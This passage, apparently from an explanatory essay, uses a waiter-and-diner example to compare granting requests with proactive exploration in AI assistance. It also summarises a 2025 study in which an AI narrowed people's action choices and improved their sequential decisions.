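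Letting the person explore requires much less knowledge. In the soup and curry example, suppose the waiter serves the most frequent request on a random 90% of visits and whatever the diner asks for on the other 10%. A diner who is stuck on soup asks for curry by mistake on 5% of visits, and the waiter grants a tenth of those requests, so the diner gets a curry about once in 200 visits. The diner will slowly learn that they prefer curry, and curry will eventually overtake soup in the waiter's count of requests. After that, the pair loses 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0015 per visit, a tenth of what the diner would lose alone.

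The waiter can speed this up by occasionally bringing the curry unasked, as with the set-aside visits described earlier. If it brings one on the fourth and sixteenth visits and both are good (probability 0.64), the diner's record for curry is two good meals out of three. The diner then starts asking for it on most visits, and the count catches up about fifteen visits later. But a waiter that does this with every dish on a long menu will also serve many that the diner has good reason to avoid. Granting requests leaves that judgement to the diner but does not help someone who never asks for anything new.

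A compromise is to limit the options and let the person choose among them. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested such a system with 1,600 people. One parameter controls how much freedom they have, and a bandit algorithm searches for the value that gives the best results. At the best settings, people using the system scored higher than either the AI alone or people without help (p = 0.01 for both comparisons). The system could tune this parameter because it had access to the score. Where success depends on a person's own preferences, a system would have to ask them how satisfied they were with the result.
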